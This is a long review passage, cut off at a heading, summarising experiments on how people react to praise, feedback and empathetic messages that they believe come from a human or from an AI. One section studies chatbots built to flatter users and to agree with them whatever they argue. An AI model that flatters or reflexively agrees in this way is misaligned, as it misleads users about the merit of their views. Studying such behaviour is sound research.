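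Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) describe Lee's approach as inferring mindlessness from people's cognitive styles. This is indirect, because a person who usually thinks analytically can still play a quiz without thinking much. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a new test of mindless against mindful anthropomorphism. The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies* defines mindful anthropomorphism as a thoughtful, sincere belief that a non-human thing has human characteristics, and reports that earlier research had given mixed results on which of the two drives people's responses. Lee's second task is better evidence than the questionnaire of how thinking changes the effect of flattery, because the experimenter decided who would be distracted.

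In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) found that participants recognised whether a source was human or AI, but that this did not systematically change their evaluations. A difference appeared only in follow-up analyses, among people who strongly held the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more objective or accurate than people. Someone who thinks this way might value a computer's compliment because it seems impartial. The finding concerns evaluations of the source in general, so people may still discount praise from AI more than they discount its other messages.

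### Compliments and agreement from a chatbot

A quiz program can flatter only by commenting on the player's answers, but a chatbot can also change the opinion it expresses to match the user's. This may please the user just as much and is less obviously flattery. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated these two kinds of behaviour. They had 224 adults in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose the subject because people in a preliminary survey were almost evenly split, with 45 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against.

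Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's view. The "adaptive" chatbots then took the participant's side, giving only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics, while the "consistent" chatbots kept presenting both. Half of each kind used a warm style and praised the participant's points, and the other half used a neutral, professional style without praise. The chats lasted about six minutes on average, and all participants knew they were talking to a language model.

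Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's authenticity by saying how artificial or insincere its responses had seemed, and whether it was pretending in order to please its users. The last item is close to a question about motive. The averages below are on a seven-point scale, where higher means more authentic.

| | Took the user's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
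| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with the user lowered the complimentary chatbots' authenticity scores by 0.48 points but raised the neutral chatbots' scores by 0.38. This 0.86-point difference in the effect of agreement was statistically significant. Averaged across chatbots that agreed and those that didn't, the complimentary ones scored only 0.11 points lower than the neutral ones, so compliments alone did little to make a chatbot seem fake.

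Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal as genuine but start to suspect a strategy when they see several together. If a chatbot compliments a user and then disagrees with her, the disagreement shows that it won't say just anything to please her. A chatbot that agrees with her in a dry tone could be responding to the strength of her argument.

The participants' comments fit this. Twenty-six of those who met the complimentary, adaptive chatbot expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A participant whose chatbot had agreed in a neutral tone considered why it agreed. He chose the more flattering explanation, that he had made good points, and did not think it was programmed to agree. In fact, Sun and Wang had instructed the chatbot to take his side whatever he argued.

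The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) explains the pattern by saying that the chatbot's changes of opinion were much less noticeable without the compliments. That may be right, but the published ratings do not show it. Participants thought the adaptive chatbots adjusted to them more than the consistent ones did (4.58 against 4.01), but Sun and Wang do not report these figures separately for chatbots that gave compliments and those that did not. Some people evidently noticed the change and approved. One wrote that an AI may adjust its view if the user's arguments are valid. If many people think so, telling users that a chatbot adapts to their opinions may not make them more wary unless they are also told that it would have agreed with a bad argument.

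The separate effects of agreement are less certain than the interaction. From the published standard errors, the 95 per cent interval for the complimentary chatbot's 0.48-point loss runs from a loss of about 1.04 to a gain of 0.08. The interval for the neutral chatbot's 0.38-point gain runs from a loss of about 0.19 to a gain of 0.95. Agreement probably does more for a neutral chatbot than for a complimentary one, but the experiment does not establish how much it helps the neutral chatbot or hurts the complimentary one.

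The chatbots also differed less in manner than their instructions would suggest. Participants rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth, friendliness and similar qualities, and the neutral ones 4.81. The neutral chatbots were more formal too, so some of the difference may have come from their tone rather than the missing praise.

Compliments affected trust in two opposing ways. They made participants feel more as though somebody was there (4.10 against 3.56), and participants who felt this more strongly trusted the chatbot more. Sun and Wang estimate that this feeling raised confidence in the chatbot's reliability and expertise by about 0.16 points and emotional trust by about 0.27. But compliments combined with agreement also seemed less authentic, and people who found the chatbot less authentic trusted it less. Because of this loss of authenticity, the effect of agreement on confidence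 was about 0.16 points lower for a complimentary chatbot than for a neutral one. These estimates rely on ratings from a single questionnaire, so some participants may have called the chatbot authentic because they already trusted it.

A chatbot can also gain trust by agreeing with people, even if it never compliments them. Participants whose chatbot took their side felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws in its responses than those who kept hearing both sides. Sun and Wang attribute this to reactance, the resentment people feel when someone seems to be pushing them towards a view.

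Attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly overall, and most people shifted by a point or less. Sun and Wang also counted how many participants kept or strengthened their original view. With the neutral chatbot that agreed, 72.9 per cent did, compared with 57.1 per cent with the neutral chatbot that presented both sides. This gap fits the worry that agreement entrenches opinions, but even with 56 people in each group, the interval around it would run from about −2 to 33 percentage points. The count also includes people whose opinion did not change at all. For the complimentary chatbots, the figures were 67.9 and 60.4 per cent, so participants who found the complimentary chatbot that agreed less genuine were still about as likely as the others to keep or strengthen their view.

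## The same feedback on real work, attributed to a person or to a machine

People playing a quiz or chatting about self-driving cars have little reason to care about a computer's feedback on them. Students revising a course essay and employees on probation have more at stake, and they can use feedback to do better. Experiments in universities and workplaces can therefore test whether the labelled source changes the quality of people's work as well as their feelings. However, most of the feedback in these experiments consists of corrections, and only one of the experiments below added praise to some people's feedback but not others'.

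### An exam essay with a compliment attached

*Response to Assessment Feedback* (Lipnevich and Smith, 2008), a report for the American testing organisation ETS, describes that experiment, which involved 464 students in introductory psychology courses. As part of the course, each student wrote a 500-word essay using theories of motivation to explain why they kept doing something they did not enjoy. A week later, the students read their feedback and revised the essay. *Effects of Differential Feedback on Students' Examination Performance* (Lipnevich and Smith, 2009) is a journal version of the report.

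One group got no detailed comments. The other two got comments on grammar, structure and content, which they believed came either from their instructor or from an intelligent computer system. In fact, both sets of comments combined the output of e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring program, with remarks on content that the research team had prepared. Half the students in each group saw the grade for their first draft, and half got a line of praise. Students who got the praise read that they had made an excellent, very good or good start, depending on their score, and that there was room for improvement. Even those who had scored below 70 out of 100 read that they had made a good start.

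Students filled in a mood questionnaire after reading the feedback and before revising. Neither praise nor the labelled source had a significant effect on positive or negative mood, and the effect of praise did not differ significantly between sources. Seeing a grade, however, raised the average negative mood score from 22.7 to 25.3, about a third of a standard deviation.

With this many students, the mood results rule out an average effect of praise larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. The estimated difference between the effects of the instructor's praise and the computer's is much less precise, with a margin of error of about 0.45 standard deviations either way. The experiment is also a poor test of whether a computer's compliment feels as good as an instructor's, because the instructor's compliment did not noticeably improve students' moods.

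Fogg and Nass's players and Mishra's participants had felt better after praise from much simpler programs. Lipnevich and Smith suspect that their praise was too weak and that more detailed, personal compliments would have had more effect. Their students read one stock sentence and then a list of mistakes. The questionnaire may also have missed some of the effect, because high scores for positive mood indicate energetic good feeling. It would not detect students becoming calmer, which was the main effect of flattery in Miura and Nittono's study.

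After revising, students rated their confidence that they had done well and their motivation to do well, each on a scale from 8 to 56. The source of the feedback made no significant difference to either rating. Praise didn't affect confidence, but seeing a grade lowered it from 45.5 to 43.4. Praised students reported slightly less motivation than the others (47.3 against 49.1). Lipnevich and Smith knew of no earlier study in which praise had reduced motivation. Perhaps praised students saw less need to try hard, but the effect was small and the researchers tested many outcomes, so it may not replicate.

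Students did rate the instructor's comments higher, at 5.95 for accuracy and 6.06 for helpfulness, compared with 5.33 and 5.44 for the computer's, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation on each measure. Some of this may be due to the wording. To make each source convincing, the researchers had the instructor's comments address students by name and kept the computer's impersonal. The computer's comments were also more tentative. For example, they described a sentence as one that "may be a fragment", where the instructor's stated that it was one. Such hedging would make feedback from any source seem less accurate.

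The appendix also shows that the effect of praise on perceived accuracy depended significantly on the source. Lipnevich and Smith do not discuss this or give the averages. It may simply reflect the students who received no detailed comments and so had little but the compliment to judge.

Scores on the revised essays hardly differed by the source of the comments. After adjusting for first-draft scores, the instructor's groups scored about 0.5 points higher than the computer's, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.6 to 1.7. Students with detailed comments averaged about 81, and those without them about 75. Students rated the computer's comments lower but improved about as much by using them.

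The effect of the source depended on whether students also saw a grade. Without one, students who believed the comments came from the instructor averaged 82.7, against 80.9 for the computer. With a grade, the averages were 79.6 and 80.4. The contrast was largest among students whose first drafts had scored below 70. When they believed the feedback came from the instructor, their revised drafts averaged 77.2 without a grade and 72.1 with one. When they believed it came from the computer, the averages were 72.1 without a grade and 75.5 with one. Each of these averages comes from only about 20 students, so the size of the contrast is very uncertain. Lipnevich and Smith suggest that a grade from a computer seemed less judgemental or personal.

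*Response to assessment feedback*, Lipnevich's dissertation on the same experiment, concludes that praise softened the harm done by an instructor's grade. Among students who saw a grade, those who also got praise did score higher (79.3 against 77.7). But these averages combine all the feedback sources. Lipnevich found no significant evidence that the pattern depended on the source of the grade, so praise may soften a bad grade from a computer just as well.

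### Feedback without a supervisor's motives

Twenty years earlier, the workplace experiment in Earley's *Computer-generated performance feedback in the magazine-subscription industry* (1988) compared feedback from a computer with identical feedback from a supervisor. According to Lipnevich and Smith's summary, employees who got the computer's feedback trusted it more, felt more capable, developed more strategies for the job and performed better.

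Feedback from a supervisor can make employees think about the supervisor's motives as well as their own work. A clerk whose supervisor tells her that she has been processing orders quickly may wonder whether he is about to ask her to work on Saturday or is building a case against a slower colleague. If a computer reports the same speed, she can immediately think about how to keep it up.

Lipnevich and Smith connect this to Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 theory that feedback helps when it directs attention to the task and does harm when it directs attention to the self, as praise and grades tend to do. Kluger and DeNisi pooled 607 results and found that feedback improved performance on average (d = 0.41) but made it worse in about a third of cases. A source without motives, such as a machine, could help by giving people less reason to wonder what an evaluator thinks of them.

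People trusted different sources in the two experiments, perhaps because the human sources had different roles. The psychology instructor had taught the theories the essay covered and helped decide what counted as a good answer, and students had no obvious reason to suspect an ulterior motive. A supervisor has more reasons to distort feedback, and people may expect a computer to be good at tracking routine work such as processing subscriptions. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the supervisor's motives and the kind of work in one experiment.

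Earley's employees trusted a computer to be right, but believing that praise is accurate is only part of what makes it pleasant. A clerk may fully believe the computer's report that she is fast and still not feel the satisfaction of having impressed her boss.

### A call centre that switched the labels

The clearest workplace evidence on labels comes from *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021). A large Asian financial company randomly divided 265 new call-centre employees into four groups. For a month, each employee made 100 calls a day to persuade customers to make overdue loan payments. Each also received a daily email that pointed out mistakes in five of the previous day's calls and suggested better wording.

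The feedback came from either an AI system or experienced managers. Separately, the company told employees that it came from either the AI system or a manager in the quality control department. Neither the employees nor the managers knew about any mislabelling. The table gives the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency.

| | Labelled as a manager | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
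| Managers wrote it | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| AI wrote it | 11,882 | 11,212 |

Employees collected 12.9 per cent more with AI-written feedback than with feedback from managers. They collected 5.4 per cent less when they believed an AI had written their feedback. The AI label lowered collections by a similar amount for both kinds of feedback, 5.6 per cent when an AI had written the emails and 4.7 per cent when managers had. After adjusting for employees' earlier results and backgrounds, Tong and colleagues estimated that the AI label reduced collections by 528 a day. Their standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of about 350 to 705.

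A comparison of only the truthfully labelled groups would have hidden both effects behind a net gain of about 7 per cent.

The AI had an advantage because its emails identified about 24 mistakes on average, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more suggestions for correcting each one. But employees learned less from the AI's feedback when they knew where it came from. By the fourth week, they had stopped making 14 of the mistakes identified in the first week, compared with about 18 for those who thought a manager had written the feedback.

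In a survey after the experiment, employees who believed the feedback came from AI trusted its quality less and worried more that AI would replace them. Tong and colleagues suggest that both reactions reduced learning. In their regressions, the AI label lowered trust by about 0.8 points, while AI authorship raised it by about 4.7. Employees evidently recognised good advice despite the label, which is evidence against the paper's description of their perceptions as the opposite of the feedback's real quality.

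The label's effect was clear among employees with three months or less on the job, but not distinguishable from zero among those with four months or more. Tong and colleagues attribute this difference to the support that established employees get from coworkers. But nobody had worked there for more than seven months, and splitting the sample made each estimate less precise, so these results do not establish that experience removes the effect.

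Lipnevich and Smith's students did not do noticeably worse when they thought a computer had commented on their essays. The call-centre employees got feedback every day for a month and, unlike the students, had a reason to dislike the AI, since it might one day take their jobs. The call-centre experiment is also limited as evidence about praise, because someone whose birthday speech a chatbot compliments is unlikely to worry about being replaced. In addition, the emails listed mistakes, and the researchers did not measure mood.

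### Equally good essays, less enjoyment

*As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* (Liu and Shi, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the essay experiment, and it separates performance from enjoyment more clearly. The analysis included 287 undergraduates who wrote an argumentative essay and revised it a week later. Some got comments from a language model, some got comments of similar length from a writing instructor, and some got only a prompt to review their work. The comments were labelled with their true source.

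Students revised equally well with comments from the AI or the teacher, averaging 54.7 and 54.6 out of 100, compared with 48.3 for those who got only the prompt. Liu and Shi had decided beforehand to treat differences of less than 0.35 standard deviations as unimportant, and their data rule out a larger difference between the AI and teacher groups. The revisions in all three groups were worse than the first drafts. Students had less time for the revisions, worked on them at the end of a long session, and got the same course credit however well they did.

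Before revising, students answered questions such as whether they would enjoy a similar task again. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 5.16 after the teacher's comments, 4.90 after the AI's and 4.61 after the prompt alone. The gap between teacher and AI is about 0.31 standard deviations (interval roughly 0.03 to 0.6). Students found the two sets of comments equally useful but felt more connected to the teacher (4.65 against 4.12). The connection measure included an item on whether the feedback made students feel that someone cared about their writing, so knowing that no person had read the essay would lower the score almost by definition.

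Lipnevich and Smith found no effect of the source on motivation, but their questionnaire measured how much students wanted to do well on the exam, and students can want a good mark without enjoying the work. Liu and Shi's study doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the source, because a teacher actually wrote one set of comments. The instructor may have written more warmly than the AI, and students could notice that even while finding the advice equally useful.

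### A teaching assistant whom half the learners doubted

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, removed that difference by having one language model write all the feedback. They recruited 150 people for an online course in programming simple graphics and analysed the 148 who submitted any code. At four points, participants submitted their code and received a mixture of encouragement and corrections. One group waited five seconds for feedback labelled as AI, another waited a minute for feedback with the same label, and a third waited a minute for feedback that supposedly came from a human teaching assistant.

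Of the 50 people in the human-label group, 23 did not believe the label. The 27 who believed it or were unsure spent 28 per cent longer on each part of the course than people who had waited equally long for AI-labelled feedback (948 seconds against 741, d = 0.61). But they did not rate the feedback as significantly more helpful, and the difference in time did not meet the stricter significance threshold that Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing several kinds of behaviour.

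The doubters wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew they were dealing with AI. They also enjoyed the course less than the believers did (4.13 against 4.81) and found the tasks less interesting (3.83 against 4.52). Morris and Maes suggest that pretending to be human and failing may be worse than being openly artificial.

These comparisons between believers and doubters are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not whether people believed them, and asked about belief only after the course. People who enjoyed the course may have been more willing to believe that a person had helped them, and people whose feedback seemed generic may have both lost interest and guessed that it did not come from a person. The two groups had similar experience and attitudes at the start, but differences between them could have arisen during the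 course.

The human-label group as a whole gave an average interest rating of about 4.20, compared with 4.22 and 4.37 in the two AI-label groups. Telling people that a human had reviewed their code therefore did not raise their interest overall, although it may have done so for those who believed it. Aharoni and Fridlund had the same problem in 2007, when most of their students doubted that the interviewer was human. Such doubt has probably become more common since, because people now know how well software can write.

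### A supervisor who leaves the review to AI

The largest differences in feeling come from an experiment that used imagined feedback. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine a performance review from a supervisor. The review praised them for meeting deadlines and advised them to pay more attention to joint discussions. Everyone read the same review, along with one of four descriptions of how the supervisor had produced it, and rated their likely reactions from 1 to 7.

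| | Supervisor wrote it | Supervisor wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, supervisor checked it | AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How they would feel | 4.76 | 4.48 | 4.43 | 3.86 |
| Effect on work motivation | 4.79 | 4.68 | 4.30 | 3.66 |
| Intention to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Effect on relationship with supervisor | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |

On all four questions, employees reacted significantly worse to a review written entirely by AI than to one written entirely by the supervisor. They expected the AI's review to reduce their motivation slightly and the same words from the supervisor to increase it. Their reactions to a review that the supervisor wrote and AI refined did not differ significantly from their reactions to one that the supervisor wrote alone.

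The employees may have been reacting to the supervisor, which would make this weaker evidence that a machine label spoils praise than it appears. In the AI version, the supervisor, whose job includes assessing them, had forwarded a program's text unchanged. They had good reason to feel slighted, and of the ratings in the table, the label made the most difference to the relationship with the supervisor. A chatbot user who asks for an opinion on a poem has not been slighted in this way.

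Marót and colleagues also warn that people were predicting their reactions to a prominent label, which may exaggerate the effect. In practice, employees would be reading about their own work and might think less about who drafted the message.

*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a study by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students rated feedback from people and from AI on their real work, before and after learning which was which. They rated the AI's feedback lower once they knew its source, especially for genuineness. This agrees with Lipnevich and Smith's ratings of accuracy and helpfulness, and none of the recent experiments repeats Earley's finding that people trust the computer more. But being asked to rate the same text again after learning its source gives students a strong hint that the source should matter.

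### Criticism and shame

If people care less about a machine's opinion, its criticism should also hurt less. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* predicts that criticism from a leader makes employees feel more ashamed than criticism from AI. *The Effect of Feedback Valence and Feedback Source on Employee Feedback Adoption* cites earlier findings that employees lose less face over negative advice from AI and rarely resist it. It suggests that AI could therefore help companies deliver unwelcome feedback.

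Employees in Marót and colleagues' study expected to feel worse when AI had written a review that included criticism, which seems to contradict this. But the review still came from their supervisor, who had read or at least sent it, so using AI did not spare them the embarrassment. It may also have insulted them by suggesting that they weren't worth the supervisor's time.

The weakest writers in Lipnevich and Smith's study fit the prediction better, since they revised more successfully after a low grade from the computer than after one from the instructor. The mood questionnaire showed that grades worsened mood across all the students, but not significantly more when they came from the instructor than from the computer. It therefore doesn't support the idea that the instructor's grade shamed the weakest writers.

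## An AI label on messages that make people feel heard

Feedback on an essay or a sales call is useful if it is right, but someone who talks about a private trouble usually wants what psychologists call feeling heard, the sense of being understood, validated and cared for. This looks harder for a machine to provide, since a program can describe a person's feelings correctly without caring about them. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), the best-known experiment on this, varied the actual and labelled sources of a reply separately.

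### One trouble and one reply

The participants, most of them in the United States, recorded themselves describing a complicated situation they were dealing with. One mother was thinking of sending her son to live with his father. Another person was deciding whether to repair or replace a truck, and a third had a coworker who never cleared out the lottery machine. Participants also rated how strongly they felt six emotions. The researchers dropped 39 people who had said too little, which left 501.

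For some participants, another participant read the transcript and wrote a reply meant to make them feel understood. For the others, Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote the reply, with instructions to be empathetic and to match the typical length of the human replies. When participants came back to read their reply, the researchers told them that either another person or Bing Chat had written it, and for roughly half of them this was false.

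Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The score for feeling heard is the average of these six ratings. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean-language statistics course page, reruns the analysis on the published data from 455 people. Its results imply approximately these average scores.

| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
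|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Bing Chat wrote it | 6.1 | 5.4 |

People who got Bing's replies scored 0.57 points higher than people who got human ones (95 per cent interval 0.32 to 0.83). The AI label lowered scores by 0.68 points (0.43 to 0.94), about half a standard deviation. The drop was almost the same for Bing's replies (d = 0.52) as for human ones (d = 0.51).

The gain and the loss were close enough in size that Wakslak, quoted by the researchers' university, said they "essentially cancel each other out" (USC, 2024). Among truthfully labeled replies, Bing's scored very slightly below people's (d = −0.08). *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes these two groups as equivalent, which is a little too strong. The interval runs from −0.34 to 0.20, so the AI replies could have been a third of a standard deviation worse.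 Still, the best estimate is that people who knew a chatbot had written their reply felt about as heard as they would have with a well-meaning stranger.

Participants also rated how accurately the reply captured what they had said, how well the responder understood them, and how close and connected they felt to the responder. The table gives the gain and the loss in points. The last column compares a truthfully labelled AI reply with a truthfully labelled human one, in standard deviations.

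| | Gain from AI wording | Cost of AI label | AI reply against human reply, both labelled truthfully (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.57 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Responder understood me | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Connection to the responder | 0.64 | 0.93 | −0.17 |

The gain from AI wording is much the same in every row, but the label lowered ratings of connection about three times as much as ratings of accuracy. This makes sense, because a reader can judge accuracy by comparing the reply with what she said, whoever wrote it. To feel connected, she needs someone to feel close to. The drop in feeling heard falls between the two, perhaps because that score mixes both kinds of question. A program's reply can affirm someone, but it is stranger to feel cared for by a program.

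### Less heard, but not clearly sadder

These ratings are partly judgments of the reply itself. The label had much less effect on how people felt afterwards, which is a more direct measure of whether it spoiled the comfort. Bing's replies left people slightly more hopeful and slightly less distressed than human replies did, by about 0.2 standard deviations each. The label changed hope and distress by about 0.15, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the upper end of the interval, about 0.33, is well below the half a standard deviation by which the label reduced feeling heard. For happiness, the difference was under 0.1.

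USC also reports an "uncanny valley" response, a sense of unease on learning that an empathetic reply came from AI. The label did affect how creeped out and ambivalent people felt, but neither effect remains statistically significant after correcting for the eleven emotions tested. The same is true of the effects of Bing's wording on hope and distress.

Participants who thought Bing had answered them felt clearly less heard, but not clearly worse. One short message may be too little to change anyone's mood about a sick parent or a lost job, in which case there was little comfort for the label to reduce. A longer exchange could comfort people more, so the label could have a larger effect on their mood.

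### What Bing wrote that people did not

Yin and colleagues examined two possible reasons for Bing's advantage. The first was its ability to detect emotions. Bing and the human writers both estimated how strongly the person felt each of six emotions, and the researchers compared these estimates with the person's own ratings. Bing was off by an average of 1.3 points and the human writers by 1.5. Bing was more accurate on sadness, fear, disgust and happiness, not clearly more accurate on surprise, and no more accurate on anger. This advantage is small and probably does not explain much of the difference in how heard people felt.

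The other was the kind of support in the replies. In a follow-up study, new raters scored Bing's replies higher than the human ones for emotional support (5.8 against 4.6) and lower for practical suggestions (3.3 against 4.3). The human writers also wrote more about their own experiences. Yin and colleagues conclude that Bing was more disciplined about offering emotional support, and they say practical suggestions may do less to make people feel heard.

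The data support the first part better than the second. Recipients felt more heard when the raters saw more emotional support in the reply, though this accounted for only about 3 per cent of the differences in how heard recipients felt. The amount of practical advice was essentially unrelated to feeling heard (a correlation of −0.02). The human writers' advice may have been a missed chance to make recipients feel heard, but there is no sign that it annoyed anyone.

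Bing's replies also contained praise, which nobody scored separately. It told a woman looking after her badly injured partner that she was very brave and compassionate, and told another woman that she had a good heart. The gain from AI wording therefore combines the effects of validation and praise, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

The replies were also formulaic. Of ten printed on the course page, eight open by saying, in these or similar words, that this "sounds like" a very difficult or stressful situation, and seven tell the person what they deserve. Each participant saw only one reply, so they could not notice the pattern. Someone who confides in the same chatbot every evening would notice it within a week, and might well find the replies less comforting, with or without a label.

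### People who already like AI

The AI label made participants feel less heard, and the effect was much larger for those who viewed Bing Chat less favorably. Participants rated their attitude to Bing Chat on a scale where zero was neutral. In the fitted model, the label lowered feeling heard by 1.3 points for people with a slightly negative attitude (−1), 0.9 points for those at zero, and less than 0.1 points for those at 2. According to USC, Wakslak wondered whether the effect will fade as people become more familiar with AI and come to like it more.

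The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign participants' attitudes, and the dataset lists the attitude questions after the ratings of the reply. If participants answered in that order, enjoying a message labeled as Bing's could have led them to say they liked Bing. That would produce some of the same pattern even if prior attitudes made no difference.

Yin and colleagues had expected the label to do harm partly because people think AI has no mind. The results fit this explanation better for connection than for feeling heard. How much the label reduced connection depended on how far participants thought Bing could think or feel, but this belief made no clear difference to how much the label reduced feeling heard. People may be able to feel understood by a message without deciding whether its source can understand them.

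### Whether the cost has shrunk

The human writers in this experiment were untrained strangers, so Bing may have had weak competition. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) suggests that training might not have helped them much. In that study of support for people facing verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after replies from language models (5.43) than after replies from human non-experts (4.39) or experts (4.15). This supports the finding that AI wording makes people feel more heard, at least in writing, but it does not show how much an AI label reduces that feeling.

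In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) report the most optimistic results on the label. They started with advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and chose the 50 most human-sounding texts of each kind. Participants read five texts and rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied they would be with the advice and how empathetic the author seemed. In the first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored higher than people's for quality (d = 0.41), and the label had no significant effect on any measure.

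The label may still have had an effect, even though none was statistically significant. Festor and colleagues had set a strict threshold of 0.01, and the p-value for quality was 0.038. All eight averages were lower under the AI label than under the human label. The researchers also excluded 288 of the original 931 participants because they could not correctly recall what they had read about who wrote the texts, and suspected that the label had been too easy to miss.

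The second experiment showed the label on every page, with a small icon of a person or a robot. Among 500 people, the AI label now lowered ratings of quality from 3.91 to 3.60 (d = 0.26) and of the sense that the author shared the friend's emotions from 3.41 to 3.08. The wording still affected quality ratings about twice as much as the label did (d = 0.53). The paper nevertheless concludes that it did not find the bias against AI that others had found. A fairer reading is that the bias was small and appeared once people noticed the label.

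The kind of task could account for the whole difference between this 0.26 and the 0.5 in the older experiment, so the two figures don't show that the label's effect has halved. Festor and colleagues' participants were judging advice to somebody else. Nobody had replied to them, so they had less of a sense of being heard for the label to reduce. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, published in the same year as the Bing experiment, had already found an effect of this smaller size. It reports that people rated advice labelled as human more empathetic than advice labelled as AI, with a d of 0.27.

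Other studies have also found that an AI label weakens a message's effect. Rubin and colleagues found this in 2025, and *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes the label effect as replicated. Kleinert and colleagues found it too, in an experiment on closeness. According to *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* (2026), people in that experiment felt closer to an AI labelled as human than to real people only when the conversation turned to emotional subjects. In small talk, they felt equally close to both. Although the paper is recent, the AI was Google's PaLM 2, which is an old model, and GPT-4 is not new either.

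None of these studies repeats the original questions with people who have real troubles and a current chatbot. An AI label may reduce the feeling of being heard less than it did with Bing Chat, but the evidence for that is thin. Participants in the experiments also don't choose who comforts them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) states its main finding in its title. If that finding is right, random assignment understates how well labelled AI support works for the people who seek it out.

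### Comfort from a source that does not judge

A newer set of experiments found that an AI label can make people feel better. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for work at a bookstore because of a traffic jam. The participants heard a recording of their supervisor being rude to them, wrote about it to a coworker or an AI system, and then listened to a supportive reply, which was the same recording in both cases.

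People who thought the support came from an AI were less anxious than those who thought it came from a human (3.19 against 3.73 on a five-point scale, d = 0.57) and less stressed (2.97 against 3.39). They also worried less about what their supporter thought of them, which statistically accounted for part of the difference. In a second experiment with 1,099 people, some participants believed that the support came from a stranger on a hotline, who could not gossip about them at work. The AI label still reduced anxiety compared with both human labels combined, but the effect was smaller (d = 0.30).

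This fits the earlier suggestion that a computer's praise can be easier to take because there is no low opinion behind it. In a pilot study, Raveendhran and Foulk found that people expected humans to be far more capable than AI of judging them negatively (6.20 against 3.76 out of 7) and of empathizing with them (6.41 against 2.69). Someone who has just been humiliated may care more about avoiding judgment than about receiving empathy.

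The bookstore and Bing experiments measured different things, so their results do not really conflict. A person can feel less cared for by a machine and also less exposed. The Bing participants had already recorded their stories when they learned who had answered, whereas the bookstore participants knew before they started writing who would read it. People who open a chatbot also know in advance, so an experiment that reveals the source only with the reply could miss a benefit of knowing it earlier.

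However, the bookstore was imaginary, and both experiments date from 2021, when few people had confided in a chatbot. In a third experiment, run in 2023, 448 people described a bad encounter of their own and got live support. Those who talked to AI were again less afraid of being judged, and they reported better well-being. But this time the AI and the human supporters wrote their own messages, so some of the benefit may have come from the AI's wording.

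## Replies believed to come from a person or from AI

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants got replies to their own emotional situations. A language model wrote every reply, and the researchers changed only what they told participants about its source. This separates the label's effect from that of the wording, so the design is a good test of how much a reply's effect depends on the belief that a person wrote it. Unlike Yin and colleagues' experiment, it can't show whether AI or people write more comforting replies.

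### How much the label mattered

Zhao (2025) describes and repeats Rubin and colleagues' first study in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. Rubin's team told some of the 725 participants that their partner was an AI and the rest that it was another participant. Each person wrote about a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while the partner supposedly composed an answer. GPT-4 wrote all the answers, with instructions to respond to the particular experience and express understanding, shared feeling and care.

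People who believed a reply came from another participant found it more empathic than those who believed it came from AI, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34, interval roughly 0.19 to 0.49). The gap was a little wider (d = 0.43) on a measure of mutual warmth, trust and uplift. Across the nine studies, the human label also made people feel more supported, strengthened positive feelings such as comfort, validation and happiness, and weakened negative ones such as annoyance and distress.

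Yin and colleagues found no clear effect of the label on mood, but with about 450 participants, they could easily have missed a small one. Rubin and colleagues had many more participants, and some of the feelings they measured, such as validation, are partly judgements of the reply.

Zhao used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4 and analysed answers from 272 people. The AI label lowered perceived empathy by 0.47 standard deviations (interval roughly 0.23 to 0.71) and mutual warmth by 0.37. These participants were much older than the original ones, with a median age of 46.5 compared with an average of 28, so the effect is not limited to young people or to one model. Empathy ratings were still high when people knew that AI had answered, averaging more than 8 out of 10.

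Each reply answered a different person's story, so the replies in the two groups were not quite identical in content, although the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* calls them that. In the first study, people also knew whom they were supposedly writing to before they began. If they wrote less to a supposed AI, as Kleinert and colleagues' students did, GPT-4 had less to respond to in the AI group, and weaker replies could explain a small part of the gap.

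### Understanding, sharing and caring

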